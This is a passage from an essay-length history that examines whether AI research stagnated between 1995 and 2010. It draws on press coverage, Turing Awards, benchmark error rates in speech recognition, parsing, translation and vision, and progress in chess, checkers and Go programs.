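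Newspaper coverage of AI recovered slightly earlier than coverage in books, rising sharply from late 2009. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz also found that articles in *The New York Times* were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, so the field had lost attention more than goodwill. Single events could still revive attention temporarily. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in 1997, almost every major American newspaper covered the match and AI research in general.

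Journalists who wrote about AI disagreed about how the field was doing. In early 2001, American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* treated thinking machines as a more distant prospect than they had once seemed. Robert Boyd's *Winning car needs no driver* (Knight Ridder, 2005), written after five driverless vehicles finished a desert race that year, described AI as "wired into almost every corner of modern society". But MIT News (2009) reported that many researchers still thought the field had spent much of its fifty years "wandering in the wilderness".

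In 2008 the technology writer James Gaskin, quoted in Slashdot's *Whatever Happened To AI?*, said that AI had been a huge disappointment if it meant self-aware, self-learning, mobile systems, but that if it included the tools developed in pursuit of such machines, people were using it whenever they searched the web or got a film recommendation from Netflix. In MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence*, the psychologist Steven Pinker regretted that since the 1980s the push to get software to market had held back theories of how minds work.

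Politicians' attention to AI stayed low for much longer. Shoham and colleagues counted mentions of AI in the US Congress from 1995 and in the British Parliament from 1980, and found that neither count jumped until 2016. By this measure the winter would have lasted well into the deep-learning boom, so political mentions of AI are a poor way to date a winter in research.

### Who avoided the name, and why

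Most of the direct evidence that people avoided the name "artificial intelligence" is from 2005 to 2008, and it is anecdotal. The entrepreneur Alex Castro told *The Economist* in June 2007 that the term "voice recognition" put investors off because they associated it, like "artificial intelligence", with systems that had too often failed to work as promised. In August 2006 Patty Tascarella reported in the *Pittsburgh Business Times* that some people thought the word "robotics" carried a stigma that made it harder to raise money.

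A third common citation is John Markoff's October 2005 report in *The New York Times*. He wrote that some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of seeming "wild-eyed dreamers", but he was describing the field "at its low point", which he treated as past. In the part of the article that BillK (2005) copied to a mailing list, Markoff reported that researchers had begun to talk about an "A.I. spring". He also dated the collapse in funding to the mid-1980s, when federal spending on AI was still rising, so his chronology is only approximate.

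John McCarthy, who named the field, told Markoff that the interest of journalists and investors had "fluctuated wildly". He said research had continued thanks to researchers' own interest and government support, especially from DARPA. The counts of papers broadly match this account, but McCarthy was not a neutral witness, and DARPA's support had fallen a good deal by the mid-1990s.

Investors' behaviour was more mixed than the stories about stigma suggest. The clearest counterexample comes from the Pittsburgh area itself. Nine months before Tascarella's report, Aethon, which made hospital robots, raised $11 million from venture capital firms, and its chief executive said he had turned other investors away (Shropshire, 2005, *Investors line up to aid hospital robot firm*). In speech recognition, BeVocal had raised more than $80 million since 1999, and Promptu had just raised another $5.6 million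 when RCR Wireless surveyed the business in *The power of voice* (2007), about two months before Castro's remark.

These cases don't refute Castro. BeVocal may have raised most of its money before the dot-com crash, and investors who lost money on speech companies in the crash would have had good reason to be wary in 2007. Robotics also had a longer history of failure. According to MIT Technology Review's *Robot Ramp-Up* (2001), telling investors that you wanted to build robots had been "a good way to scare away venture capital" for the previous two decades. The article reported that a Chicago firm had started what it called the first venture fund exclusively for robotics. The fund had raised $5 million, compared with the $105 billion of venture capital invested the year before.

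A company with money and customers risked little by using the name. According to *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007), an essay based on a visit to Google's research staff, the company's business leaders talked enthusiastically about the future of AI, and the company had hired many people with doctorates in the subject. IBM began developing Watson, a question-answering system, around 2005 and promoted it as artificial intelligence. A small start-up had more to lose if an investor associated the name with the AI failures of the 1980s, which may be why the complaints came from entrepreneurs.

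Some researchers used other names for reasons unrelated to stigma. Haigh thinks the winter had damaged the name, but he also notes that symbolic methods dominated groups such as AAAI, so neural-network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine-learning researchers to join its programme committee and found that few were interested. They had their own conferences by then, and some may never have called their work "artificial intelligence".

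Renaming is also older than any AI winter. McCarthy said he invented the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s partly to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, according to a newsletter from the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's for the field's fiftieth anniversary. A new name can therefore just as easily mean that a field is starting as that an old one is declining.

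### The Turing Awards

Haigh also treats the Turing Award record as a sign that AI had lost prestige. Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy won the award for AI in 1994. From 1995 to 2010, it recognised work on other subjects, such as databases, cryptography and networking. Judea Pearl, who had developed Bayesian networks, won the next award for AI in 2011.

The 2010 award is a doubtful member of this list. It went to Leslie Valiant of Harvard, and the official citation praises his contributions to the theory of computation, "including the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning". That theory gives a precise meaning to learning from examples. Choose a tolerable error rate ε and a tolerable risk of failure δ. A learning method succeeds if

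probability that its rule is wrong on at most a share ε of new cases ≥ 1 − δ

and if the examples and computing time it needs do not grow too fast as ε and δ shrink. With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, for instance, the method must produce a rule that is at least 95% accurate in at least 99% of attempts.

PAC learning is a foundation of machine-learning theory, so a historian who counts machine learning as AI should count at least part of this award. But the committee placed it under the theory of computation, and the rest of the citation covers parallel computing and the complexity of counting and algebraic problems. Haigh's claim is accurate if AI means work honoured under that name. If AI includes machine learning, the gap shrinks from sixteen years to fifteen, which makes little difference to his argument.

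A more serious difficulty is that awards often come long after the work they recognize. Valiant published his theory of learning in 1984, and Pearl's main book on probabilistic reasoning appeared in 1988, so both waited more than twenty years. Feigenbaum won for expert systems seven years after the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The awards from 1995 to 2010 therefore reflect how committees valued earlier research more than what AI researchers were doing at the time. Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 award, partly for work on neural networks they did during the supposed winter.

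An earlier gap was longer. After Allen Newell and Herbert Simon won the Turing Award in 1975, no award went to AI until 1994, and the eighteen years between include the whole expert-systems boom. AI had won in 4 of the 29 years from 1966 to 1994. If each later year had the same chance, the probability of sixteen years without an AI award would be (25/29)^16, or about 9%. A gap that long is unusual but hardly needs a winter to explain it. The awards are therefore weak evidence for a winter in either research or reputation.

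### The claim that successful AI stops being called AI

Defenders of the period often argue that AI succeeded but then went by other names. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that much cutting-edge AI had filtered into general applications, and that people stop calling something AI once it becomes useful and common enough. In 1999, the National Research Council similarly described AI's major commercial successes as mostly hidden inside larger software systems.

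The argument is easy to test for a particular product. It holds only if people called the work AI before it succeeded and stopped doing so afterwards.

| Product | Did people call the work AI beforehand? | What happened to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Business-rule software | Yes, as expert systems | Companies renamed it "business logic" |
| Office 97 assistant | Yes, it used Bayesian networks from AI research | Microsoft built it into an office program |
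| Dragon dictation | Partly: DARPA did, IBM's speech group did not | Dragon sold it as speech recognition |
| Cheque reader | Seldom: the main AI textbooks had left out neural networks | It later became a well-known AI success |
| Robotic vacuum cleaner | Yes, Brooks ran MIT's AI laboratory | Markoff still called it AI in 2005 |

Business-rule software fits the argument best. The Office assistant supports the National Research Council's version, in which users no longer notice the AI inside a product. The cheque reader shows almost the reverse of Bostrom's pattern, because neural networks were first called AI long after they had become useful. The vacuum cleaner was still called AI while it sold in the millions.

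Shoham and colleagues counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in listed companies' earnings calls from 2007 onward. Technology companies began to mention both more often in 2015, and most other industries followed a year later. If companies had replaced the older term with the newer one, "machine learning" would have been common while "artificial intelligence" was rare. Relabelling as machine learning therefore does not explain why companies rarely mentioned AI in these calls from 2007 to 2010, though they may have used other names or seen no reason to discuss their methods.

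The argument cannot be proved wrong if its defenders decide what counts as AI after seeing what worked. Relational databases, which store facts in linked tables and answer questions about them, illustrate the problem. Haigh compares them with expert systems because both began as bold ideas in research laboratories and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. A defender could call relational databases AI under another name because they answer questions from stored facts, but they came from database research. Counting them as an AI success would mean that no useful program could ever be evidence against the field.

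The case for a winter can become impossible to disprove in the same way. Someone who accepts only self-aware, mobile machines as AI can dismiss every product in the table, and could also have dismissed the products of the 1980s boom. The fairest rule is to classify work by what its researchers and funders called it when they began. By that rule, business-rule software, the Office assistant and the vacuum cleaner count as commercial successes for AI, at least in sales. Dragon partly counts, and the cheque reader belongs to a neighbouring field that AI later absorbed.

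## Measured progress in speech, language and vision

Between 1995 and 2010, computers got measurably better at transcribing speech, working out the grammar of sentences, translating text and recognising objects in photographs. The best records are for telephone speech, where the lowest error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to about 15% in 2004, nearly as fast per year as during the deep-learning boom. It then seems to have changed little until about 2010. If there was a winter in research results, it came late and affected some tasks more than others.

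### How a shared evaluation works

In a shared evaluation, research groups run their systems on the same material, and an organiser scores the results in the same way. The groups first receive training data, such as recordings with correct transcripts, to build their systems. The organiser keeps a separate test set hidden until the evaluation begins. For American speech research, the organiser was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that has supplied such tests since 1987, according to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*.

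Fixed tests show when progress has stalled. If a system from 2004 makes as many mistakes as one from 2003 on the same recordings, the year's work produced no gain on that task, even if researchers published many papers.

The speech researchers adopted this method after a dispute over whether an earlier project had met its goals. In the 1970s DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years on systems meant to understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon, may have exceeded the goals. But nobody had settled the details of the test at the start, and some DARPA managers concluded that the effort had failed. The agency dropped the planned second phase. When DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. The National Research Council credits the yearly evaluations with quickly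 spreading successful techniques to every participant, including groups at AT&T, Cambridge University and LIMSI in France.

The same report mentions that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried. For example, in a reader's comment under Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), Athanassios Protopapas recalled a 1996 job interview at BBN, one of the regular participants, where he said he wanted to work on neural networks for speech and was "almost laughed out of the room". A falling error rate therefore shows that the favoured method was improving, but is little evidence about the methods that researchers had dropped.

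Organisers also tended to set harder tasks once systems did well. Speech researchers moved from newspaper text read aloud to news broadcasts and telephone calls, so a chart of each year's best score can look flat even as the systems improve. Scores are comparable only when systems are tested on the same kind of speech, and ideally on the same recordings.

### Word error rate and relative error reduction

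Speech researchers compare a system's transcript with a careful human one and count three kinds of mistake: substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). Then

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose someone says "please call me back tomorrow" and a computer transcribes this as "please call back to morrow". It has dropped "me", added "to" and replaced "tomorrow" with "morrow". Three errors for five spoken words give a word error rate of 60%, although a reader could still guess the message.

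In a telephone speech test that NIST (2000) ran with 42,993 spoken words, for example, the best system, from Cambridge, substituted 15.2% of the words, deleted 7.7% and inserted extra words equal to 2.5% of the total. Its error rate was the sum of these, 25.4%, or about 10,900 mistakes. It made at least one mistake in 65% of the utterances.

To compare two systems, researchers usually ask what share of the old errors the new system removes:

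relative error reduction = (old error rate − new error rate) ÷ old error rate

Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, compared their 2003 and 2004 systems on one fixed set of recordings. The error rate fell from 17.5% to 13.5%, a drop of 4 percentage points and a relative reduction of about 23%. A drop from 50% to 46% is also 4 points, but it removes only 8% of the errors. Relative figures are fairer for comparing periods that started from different error rates, but they can exaggerate the progress of a mature system, because going from 2% to 1% counts as a 50% reduction.

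### Broadcast news, 1995 to 1998

NIST began with a pilot study in 1995 using the American business radio programme "Marketplace", in which the lowest error rate was 27%. The best systems got 16.2% of words wrong in the 1997 test and 13.5% in the 1998 test (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*).

The error rate halved in three years, which is fast progress, though the recordings changed from year to year and the pilot used a single programme. Between 1997 and 1998, the error rate fell by 17% in relative terms. More than one laboratory made this progress. IBM had the lowest error rate in 1998, but the differences between IBM, LIMSI and Cambridge were not statistically significant.

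Speed improved as well. The best system of 1998 needed about 2,000 hours of computing for each hour of audio. NIST therefore ran a second contest for systems that took less than ten hours per hour of audio. The winner's error rate was 16.1%, about the same as the previous year's best result with no time limit.

Transcripts with this many errors were already useful for searching. In another 1998 test, groups used written queries to find stories in about 100 hours of news. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best search program scored 0.567 with flawless transcripts and 0.508 with transcripts from a Dragon recogniser.

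### Telephone speech, 1995 to 2004

Ordinary conversation is much harder to transcribe than broadcast news, because people mumble, interrupt themselves and start again. The main collection of conversations used in research was Switchboard, more than 2,900 telephone calls in which strangers discussed a set topic. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) reports that the first published attempt to transcribe Switchboard had an error rate of about 78%. That attempt was part of a study mainly about identifying speakers and topics, so 78% is a poor starting point for measuring progress.

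By 1995 one group had cut its error rate from around 70% to around 50%. IBM reached 43% the same year, which is the first figure in the short history in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). The next figures there are 19.3% for Cambridge in 2000 and 15.2% for IBM in 2004. These come from different recordings, and the 19.3% covers only the easier half of the 2000 test. Cambridge's overall error rate on that test was 25.4%, which implies a rate of about 31% on the other half, made up of calls between friends and relatives.

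The tests may have become easier, which would make the systems seem better than they were. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) helps to settle this, because it reports how a single modern system performed on the old tests.

| Year of test | Best official result at the time | IBM's 2017 system on the same test |
|---|---|---|
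| 2000 | 25.4% | 7.9% (average of the two halves) |
| 2002 | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| 2003 | 20.4% | 8.3% |
| 2004 | 15.2% | 8.0% |

The 2017 system had similar error rates on the four tests, so most of the fall from 25.4% to 15.2% probably reflects better systems. The check is imperfect because the 2017 system was trained on Fisher, a newer collection of calls that resembled the later tests. Fisher calls were easier for systems of the time. One BBN system made errors on 28.6% of words in the Switchboard part of the 2003 test and on 20.3% in the Fisher part.

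Comparisons on identical recordings avoid this problem, and they also show rapid progress. Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues (2006) reported in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* that IBM's 2004 system had an error rate of 16.1% on the 2003 test, a relative reduction of 21% from the previous year's winner. BBN and LIMSI achieved a 23% reduction in the same year, a largely independent measurement, and their new system ran more than 20 times faster than the old one.

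Much of this progress came from more data. DARPA's speech programme of 2002 to 2004 paid for thousands of hours of new recordings, and IBM trained on about ten times as much speech as before. BBN attributed 3.5 of the 5.1 percentage points of improvement in its part of the joint system to the new recordings, and the rest to four technical improvements. The progress was real but expensive, which made it vulnerable to cuts in DARPA's budget.

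Progress was also uneven between laboratories. Dragon ran its 1998 system on the 2000 test and got 30.0%, about as good as the new entries from AT&T, BBN and SRI, which ranged from 29.0% to 30.2%. Only Cambridge was clearly ahead. Researchers at the other sites could reasonably have felt that they were making little progress.

### The "death of speech recognition"

In *Rest in Peas* (May 2010), the writer Robert Fortner declared that speech recognition had died without anyone noticing. He wrote that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80%, far below human level, and that more data and computing power had made no difference. DARPA had then moved its money elsewhere, and NIST had stopped testing conversational speech after 2002.

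His dates are wrong. NIST tested telephone speech in 2003 and 2004, and the best error rate fell by more than a third between the 2002 and 2004 tests. More data made a large difference in those years.

A plateau from 2004 to 2010 is much easier to defend. Saon and his colleagues call 2004 the height of the older technology, which used Gaussian mixtures (sums of bell curves) to describe how each speech sound varies. Xuedong Huang, James Baker and Raj Reddy say in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that the leading systems typically still used those mixtures until 2010. *Deep Speech* (2014) lists a later system of this type with an error rate of 25.8% on the full 2000 test, no better than Cambridge's 25.4% in 2000. The later system was a baseline without the many extra processing stages of a contest entry, so its result doesn't prove that the method had reached its limit. Fortner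 also cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon who checked in 2006 and found accuracy unchanged.

There is little evidence for these years because official testing had moved to other tasks. DARPA's programme ended in 2004, and NIST's 2009 transcription test covered only meetings, which were harder to transcribe. In an early meeting test, error rates with a microphone close to each speaker were similar to those for telephone calls, but NIST found them nearly twice as high with a single microphone further away. Some research effort went into other languages and translation. Progress on transcribing English telephone speech may therefore have stalled partly because fewer people were paid to work on it, so the plateau may have resulted from a funding decision as much as a technical limit.

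Industry objected to Fortner's standard of success. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compared him to someone who declares aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't fly to the moon. The comparison is a fair reply to the word "death", but it doesn't answer the claim that accuracy had stopped improving. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* described his argument more narrowly, as mostly about stagnant research.

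The plateau ended around the time he was writing. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network and cut the error rate on the Fisher part of the 2003 test from 27.4% to 18.5%. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, reported an error reduction of more than 40% on Switchboard and called it arguably the largest gain from any single technology in the field.

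The starting error rate of 27.4% makes the improvement look bigger than it was, because it came from a simple system that processed the audio once and did not adapt to each speaker. BBN had already reached 17.9% on the same Fisher calls in 2004 with a system that did adapt. The first deep networks roughly matched the best work of the previous decade with far simpler systems. Researchers made large gains over that earlier work when they combined the new networks with the old refinements and more data, and by 2015 IBM had reached an error rate of 8.0% on the Switchboard half of the 2000 test.

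### Parsing

A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, for example which words form the subject. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, statistical parsers had replaced parsers based on hand-written rules in mainstream research by about 1992. They learned from the Penn Treebank, a large body of text that Mitch Marcus's team at the University of Pennsylvania had marked up with sentence structures.

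Researchers trained on one fixed part of the collection's Wall Street Journal articles and tested on another. The usual score combines precision, the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct phrases that it finds. The main results were

- 87.8% for Michael Collins's parser in 1997
- 89.5% for Eugene Charniak's in 2000
- 91.0% for Charniak and Mark Johnson's in 2005
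- 92.1% for David McClosky, Charniak and Johnson's in 2006, which also learned from its own analyses of unmarked text

Parsing error fell from 12.2% to 7.9% in nine years, a relative reduction of 35%. This progress was steady but much slower than in speech. For most of the next decade, new parsers improved on the 7.9% error by only a fraction of a percentage point.

As further evidence of failure, Fortner quoted Ted Briscoe of Cambridge, who estimated that parsers were "very crudely" about 80% right on unrestricted text. His estimate is compatible with a score of 92% on newspaper articles, because these are tidier than most writing and the parsers had trained on articles from the same newspaper.

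### Translation

IBM researchers showed in the late 1980s that a computer could learn to translate by analyzing many documents available in two languages. Their first models worked mostly word by word. Around 2003, Philipp Koehn, Franz Josef Och and others moved to short sequences of words, usually called phrases. A phrase-based system can learn a translation for "of course" as a whole, which can't be worked out from "of" and "course" separately.

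NIST began official machine translation tests in 2001. Research groups used their systems to translate Arabic and Chinese news into English, and a program computed the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human versions of the same text. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match, but even human translators rarely come close to that.

In the 2005 test, Google's statistical system scored about 0.51 for Arabic and 0.35 for Chinese. Systran, an established company whose software relied mainly on hand-written rules, scored about 0.11 and 0.15. Statistical methods had taken a wide lead in the official tests within a few years.

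The gap in quality was probably smaller than the gap in scores. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Koehn compared BLEU with human judgments and found that it badly underestimated a rule-based system. A rule-based system may choose a good wording that differs from the reference translations, while a statistical system tends to reproduce common phrases.

The yearly results are also hard to turn into a trend, because the news articles changed and a score of 0.40 on one set can represent better translation than 0.45 on another. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how fast translation improved each year, though they are strong evidence that a lasting new method arrived in the middle of the supposed winter.

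### Faces and objects

The best-known advance in computer vision from these years was mainly a gain in speed. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector that processed 15 small images a second on an ordinary computer. It was about as accurate as the best earlier detectors and about 15 times faster than a leading one based on neural networks. Measures of accuracy would hardly show this advance, but the speed made face detection practical in cheap devices such as digital cameras.

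Recognising many kinds of object was much harder. Caltech-101, a 2004 collection, contains pictures from 101 categories such as pianos and starfish. With 15 training pictures per category, early systems named the right category in about 18% of cases. By 2006 a method from Svetlana Lazebnik and colleagues had reached 56%, and by 2009 the best published results were around 67% or higher.

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge ran every year from 2005 to 2012 and used ordinary photographs from the web. It grew from 4 object categories to 20. In its detection task, a program had to find each object and draw a box around it. Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues reported in 2008 that their detector doubled the best 2006 score for finding people. The detector also beat the best 2007 results in 10 of the 20 categories.

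Progress in detection then slowed. Ross Girshick and colleagues introduced a detector based on deep networks in 2014. They wrote that scores had plateaued in the preceding years, with small gains from combining existing methods. On the 2007 test, a late version of Felzenszwalb's detector had an average precision of 33.7% and Girshick's had 58.5%.

ImageNet was a far larger test. In its yearly challenge, which began in 2010, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among the program's five best guesses.

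| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Relative reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a deep neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. A version trained on extra pictures had an error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used older methods, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. AlexNet also did better on the 2010 pictures, with an error of 17.0% compared with 25.7% for the best earlier published method, so its lead did not depend on an easier test.

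### Did researchers just tune their systems to the tests?

Thousands of researchers spent years on a few test sets, and some of their gains may have come from learning the peculiarities of those tests. This risk was smallest in NIST's speech and translation contests, which mostly used new material each year. It was greater in parsing, where researchers had the answers to the test section.

Later speech results have a clear flaw, because 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard half of the 2000 test also appear in the training data, some of them in as many as eight conversations. IBM's 2017 system had a record error rate of 5.5% on that half, but about 8% on the tests from 2002 to 2004, which had not been used for more than a decade. The record score overstated the system's accuracy, but 8% was still only about half of IBM's winning 15.2% on the 2004 test.

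Cambridge's results from 2002 show the same effect during the supposed winter. With the same training data, two changes of method cut the error rate by 20% on familiar Switchboard calls, 13% on a second collection of calls and 11% on mobile calls. By this measure, a bit more than half of the improvement carried over to less familiar speech.

Parsing gains carried over better to other kinds of text. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson tested parsers trained on the Wall Street Journal on the Brown corpus, a mixed collection that includes fiction. Charniak's earlier parser scored 89.7% on the Journal but 82.9% on Brown, so worries about tuning to newspaper text were justified. But the improvements of 2005 and 2006 raised the Brown score to 87.8% and removed a larger share of the errors on Brown than on the Journal.

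Caltech-101 was the least reliable measure of progress. Its objects are mostly large and centred, and in 2008 Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo showed that a deliberately crude model of the first stage of visual processing in the brain could beat the leading systems on it. The same model failed on a simpler test in which objects varied in position, size and angle. The rise from 18% to 67% therefore overstates how much computers had improved at recognising objects in general.

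Tuning affected the later boom too. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test by following the original procedure, and existing systems were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. Systems that did better on the old test still did better on the new one.

### Rates of progress before and after 2012

Comparing yearly rates is a fairer test of progress before 2012, because the striking results after that year can make everything earlier look like stagnation. The table gives the average relative reduction in error per year, calculated as 1 − (final error ÷ starting error)^(1/years).

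| Task | Years | Error at start and end | Average reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech | 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 15% |
| Telephone speech | 2000–2004 | 25.4% to 15.2% | 12% |
| Telephone speech | 2004–2017 | 15.2% to 8.0% | 5% |
| Telephone speech, Switchboard half of the 2000 test | 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.5% | 17% |
| Parsing | 1997–2006 | 12.2% to 7.9% | 5% |
| Parsing | 2006–2018 | 7.9% to 4.9% | 4% |
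| ImageNet | 2010–2011 | 28.2% to 25.8% | 9% |
| ImageNet | 2012–2015 | 16.4% to 3.6% | 40% |

The first two speech rates are approximate because the recordings changed. Even so, speech recognition improved almost as fast between 1995 and 2004 as in the best years of deep learning. Attendance at AI conferences was lowest in 1999, in the middle of this progress, so it is a poor guide to how research was going.

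On the table's figures, if the error on telephone speech had kept falling by 12% a year after 2004, it would have reached 8% in about 2009, eight years earlier than it did. That rate would have been hard to sustain, since the easiest errors usually go first, but the comparison suggests that the stall held back real progress in speech recognition.

Parsing improved slightly faster before 2006 than on average over the following twelve years, which include the first large neural language models. Vision is the task that did improve much faster during the boom. On ImageNet, older methods were improving slowly by 2011 and not at all in 2012, and deep networks then removed about 40% of the remaining errors each year. However, ImageNet can't show whether vision stagnated in the 1990s or early 2000s, because its first contest was in 2010.

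## Games, reasoning and driverless vehicles: progress and the part played by faster computers

Programs that play games, solve logical puzzles or steer vehicles also improved a great deal between 1995 and 2010. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and ten years later six driverless vehicles completed a course with traffic on it. Computers became at least a hundred times faster over these years, but tests of old and new software on the same machines suggest that faster hardware was not the only cause of the progress. Where researchers have tried to separate the effects of hardware and software, better algorithms usually account for somewhere between a third and a half of the progress, and in a few cases for more.

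### Deep Blue

A chess program works mainly by search. It tries each possible move, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, down to some depth. It scores the positions it reaches with a formula that weighs things like captured pieces and the safety of the king, then works backwards, assuming that both players choose their best moves. Each extra level of depth multiplies the work. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that a computer must be six times faster to search one level deeper.

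In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5. Kasparov had beaten the previous version 4 to 2 in February 1996. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes a 32-node computer with 512 special chess chips that evaluated about 200 million positions a second, twice as many as the year before. A good program on a home computer evaluated about 20,000 a second.

IBM worked on Deep Blue's chess knowledge as well as its speed, and had hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work on that knowledge full time. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, called speed important but secondary. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so 512 of them could in theory have searched more than a billion. Deep Blue reached about a fifth of that, because it is hard to divide a search so that every chip always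 has useful work.

Six games are too few to show who was stronger. Kasparov lost the last one in 19 moves after a well-known opening mistake, and he resigned the second in a position he could have drawn. Deep Blue had allowed the draw by mistake, because the saving moves lay slightly beyond the depth of its search. The match is better evidence that computers had reached the top level, since Kasparov had easily beaten the same team's machine in 1989.

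Ratings provide a longer record. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of points the stronger one will score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

Grace found that the best chess program on a Swedish rating list gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. At that rate, the best program of 2007 was about 600 points ahead of the best program of 1995, a lead large enough to score about 97% against it.

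It is hard to say how much of this came from faster computers. Chess programmers commonly estimate that doubling processor speed adds 60 points, but Grace calculated only 0 to 30 points per doubling, based on what happened when the Swedish list changed its machines in 2008. If processor speed doubled every two years, Grace's range implies that hardware contributed between 0 and 60% of the yearly gain. Grace estimates that it contributed roughly half.

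A match in 2006 is more informative about progress in software. Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on a personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 to 2 while evaluating about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a checkmate in one move, so the score overstates the program's advantage. But a machine that slow could hardly have competed with him unless the software had become much better at choosing which moves to examine.

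### Checkers

Solving a game means proving how it ends when neither player makes a mistake. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and the team considered it roughly a million times more complex than Connect Four.

The team used one set of programs to calculate the correct result for every position with ten pieces or fewer, 39 trillion in all. Another set searched forward from the start of the game until each line of play reached one of those positions. The proof took about 10^14 calculations, according to History of Information, or one for every five million possible positions. It needed so few because proving that a player can always draw requires finding only one good move for that player at each turn, though it also requires considering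 every reply by the opponent.

Faster computers were essential to solving checkers. Schaeffer (2007) called the 1989 plan naive because the game was so large and the computers of the time were so limited. The work ran through nearly all of the supposed winter, so at least one laboratory could sustain a very long project.

### Monte Carlo tree search in Go

Go resisted the methods that worked for chess. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring an unfinished position. In 2006 Rémi Coulom in France introduced a way around the second problem in his program Crazy Stone. The program finishes the game many times with largely random moves and counts how often each side wins. This became known as Monte Carlo tree search. It repeats four steps thousands of times before each move:

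1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves already in the program's record until it reaches a position with an untried move.
2. Add that move to the record.
3. Play the rest of the game out quickly, mostly at random.
4. Update the number of tries and wins for every recorded move that led to this result.

The first step needs a rule for what counts as promising. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the best-known one in 2006, which picks the move with the highest value of

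wins ÷ tries + c × √(ln(total tries) ÷ tries)

Here "total tries" counts the tries of all the moves available in that position, and c is a constant that the programmer chooses. The first part favours moves that have done well, while the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried and shrinks as the program tries a move more often.

Suppose the program has won 42 of 70 games with move A and 15 of 30 with move B. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.26 = 0.86 and B scores 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89. The program tries B next, although A has the better record, because 30 games are not enough to rule B out. Over many tries the program spends most of its time on the best moves without abandoning the others too early.

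Practical programs added a good deal to this. *The Computational Intelligence of MoGo Revealed in Taiwan's Computer Go Tournaments* describes how MoGo, a French program, also used patterns from databases and rules from experts. When evaluating a move, MoGo also counted results from games in which that move came later.

In August 2008 the Go program MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, a professional ranked 8 dan, by 1.5 points. Kim had given it a handicap of nine stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. He rated MoGo at "two or maybe three dan" (American Go E-Journal, 2008), the level of a strong club player. Another program, Crazy Stone, beat a different professional with a handicap of eight stones in September and seven in December.

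Ten years earlier, Martin Müller, a strong amateur, had given the program Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and still won. The fall from 29 stones to seven exaggerates the progress. According to notes on computer-go.info, a website that lists matches between people and programs, Müller had learned that program's weaknesses over many games. Such knowledge helps less against Monte Carlo programs, whose play is partly random.

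Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Few programs entered human tournaments before the mid-2000s, so the early part of the estimate is based on programmers' guesses. The estimate therefore can't show whether progress jumped in 2006.

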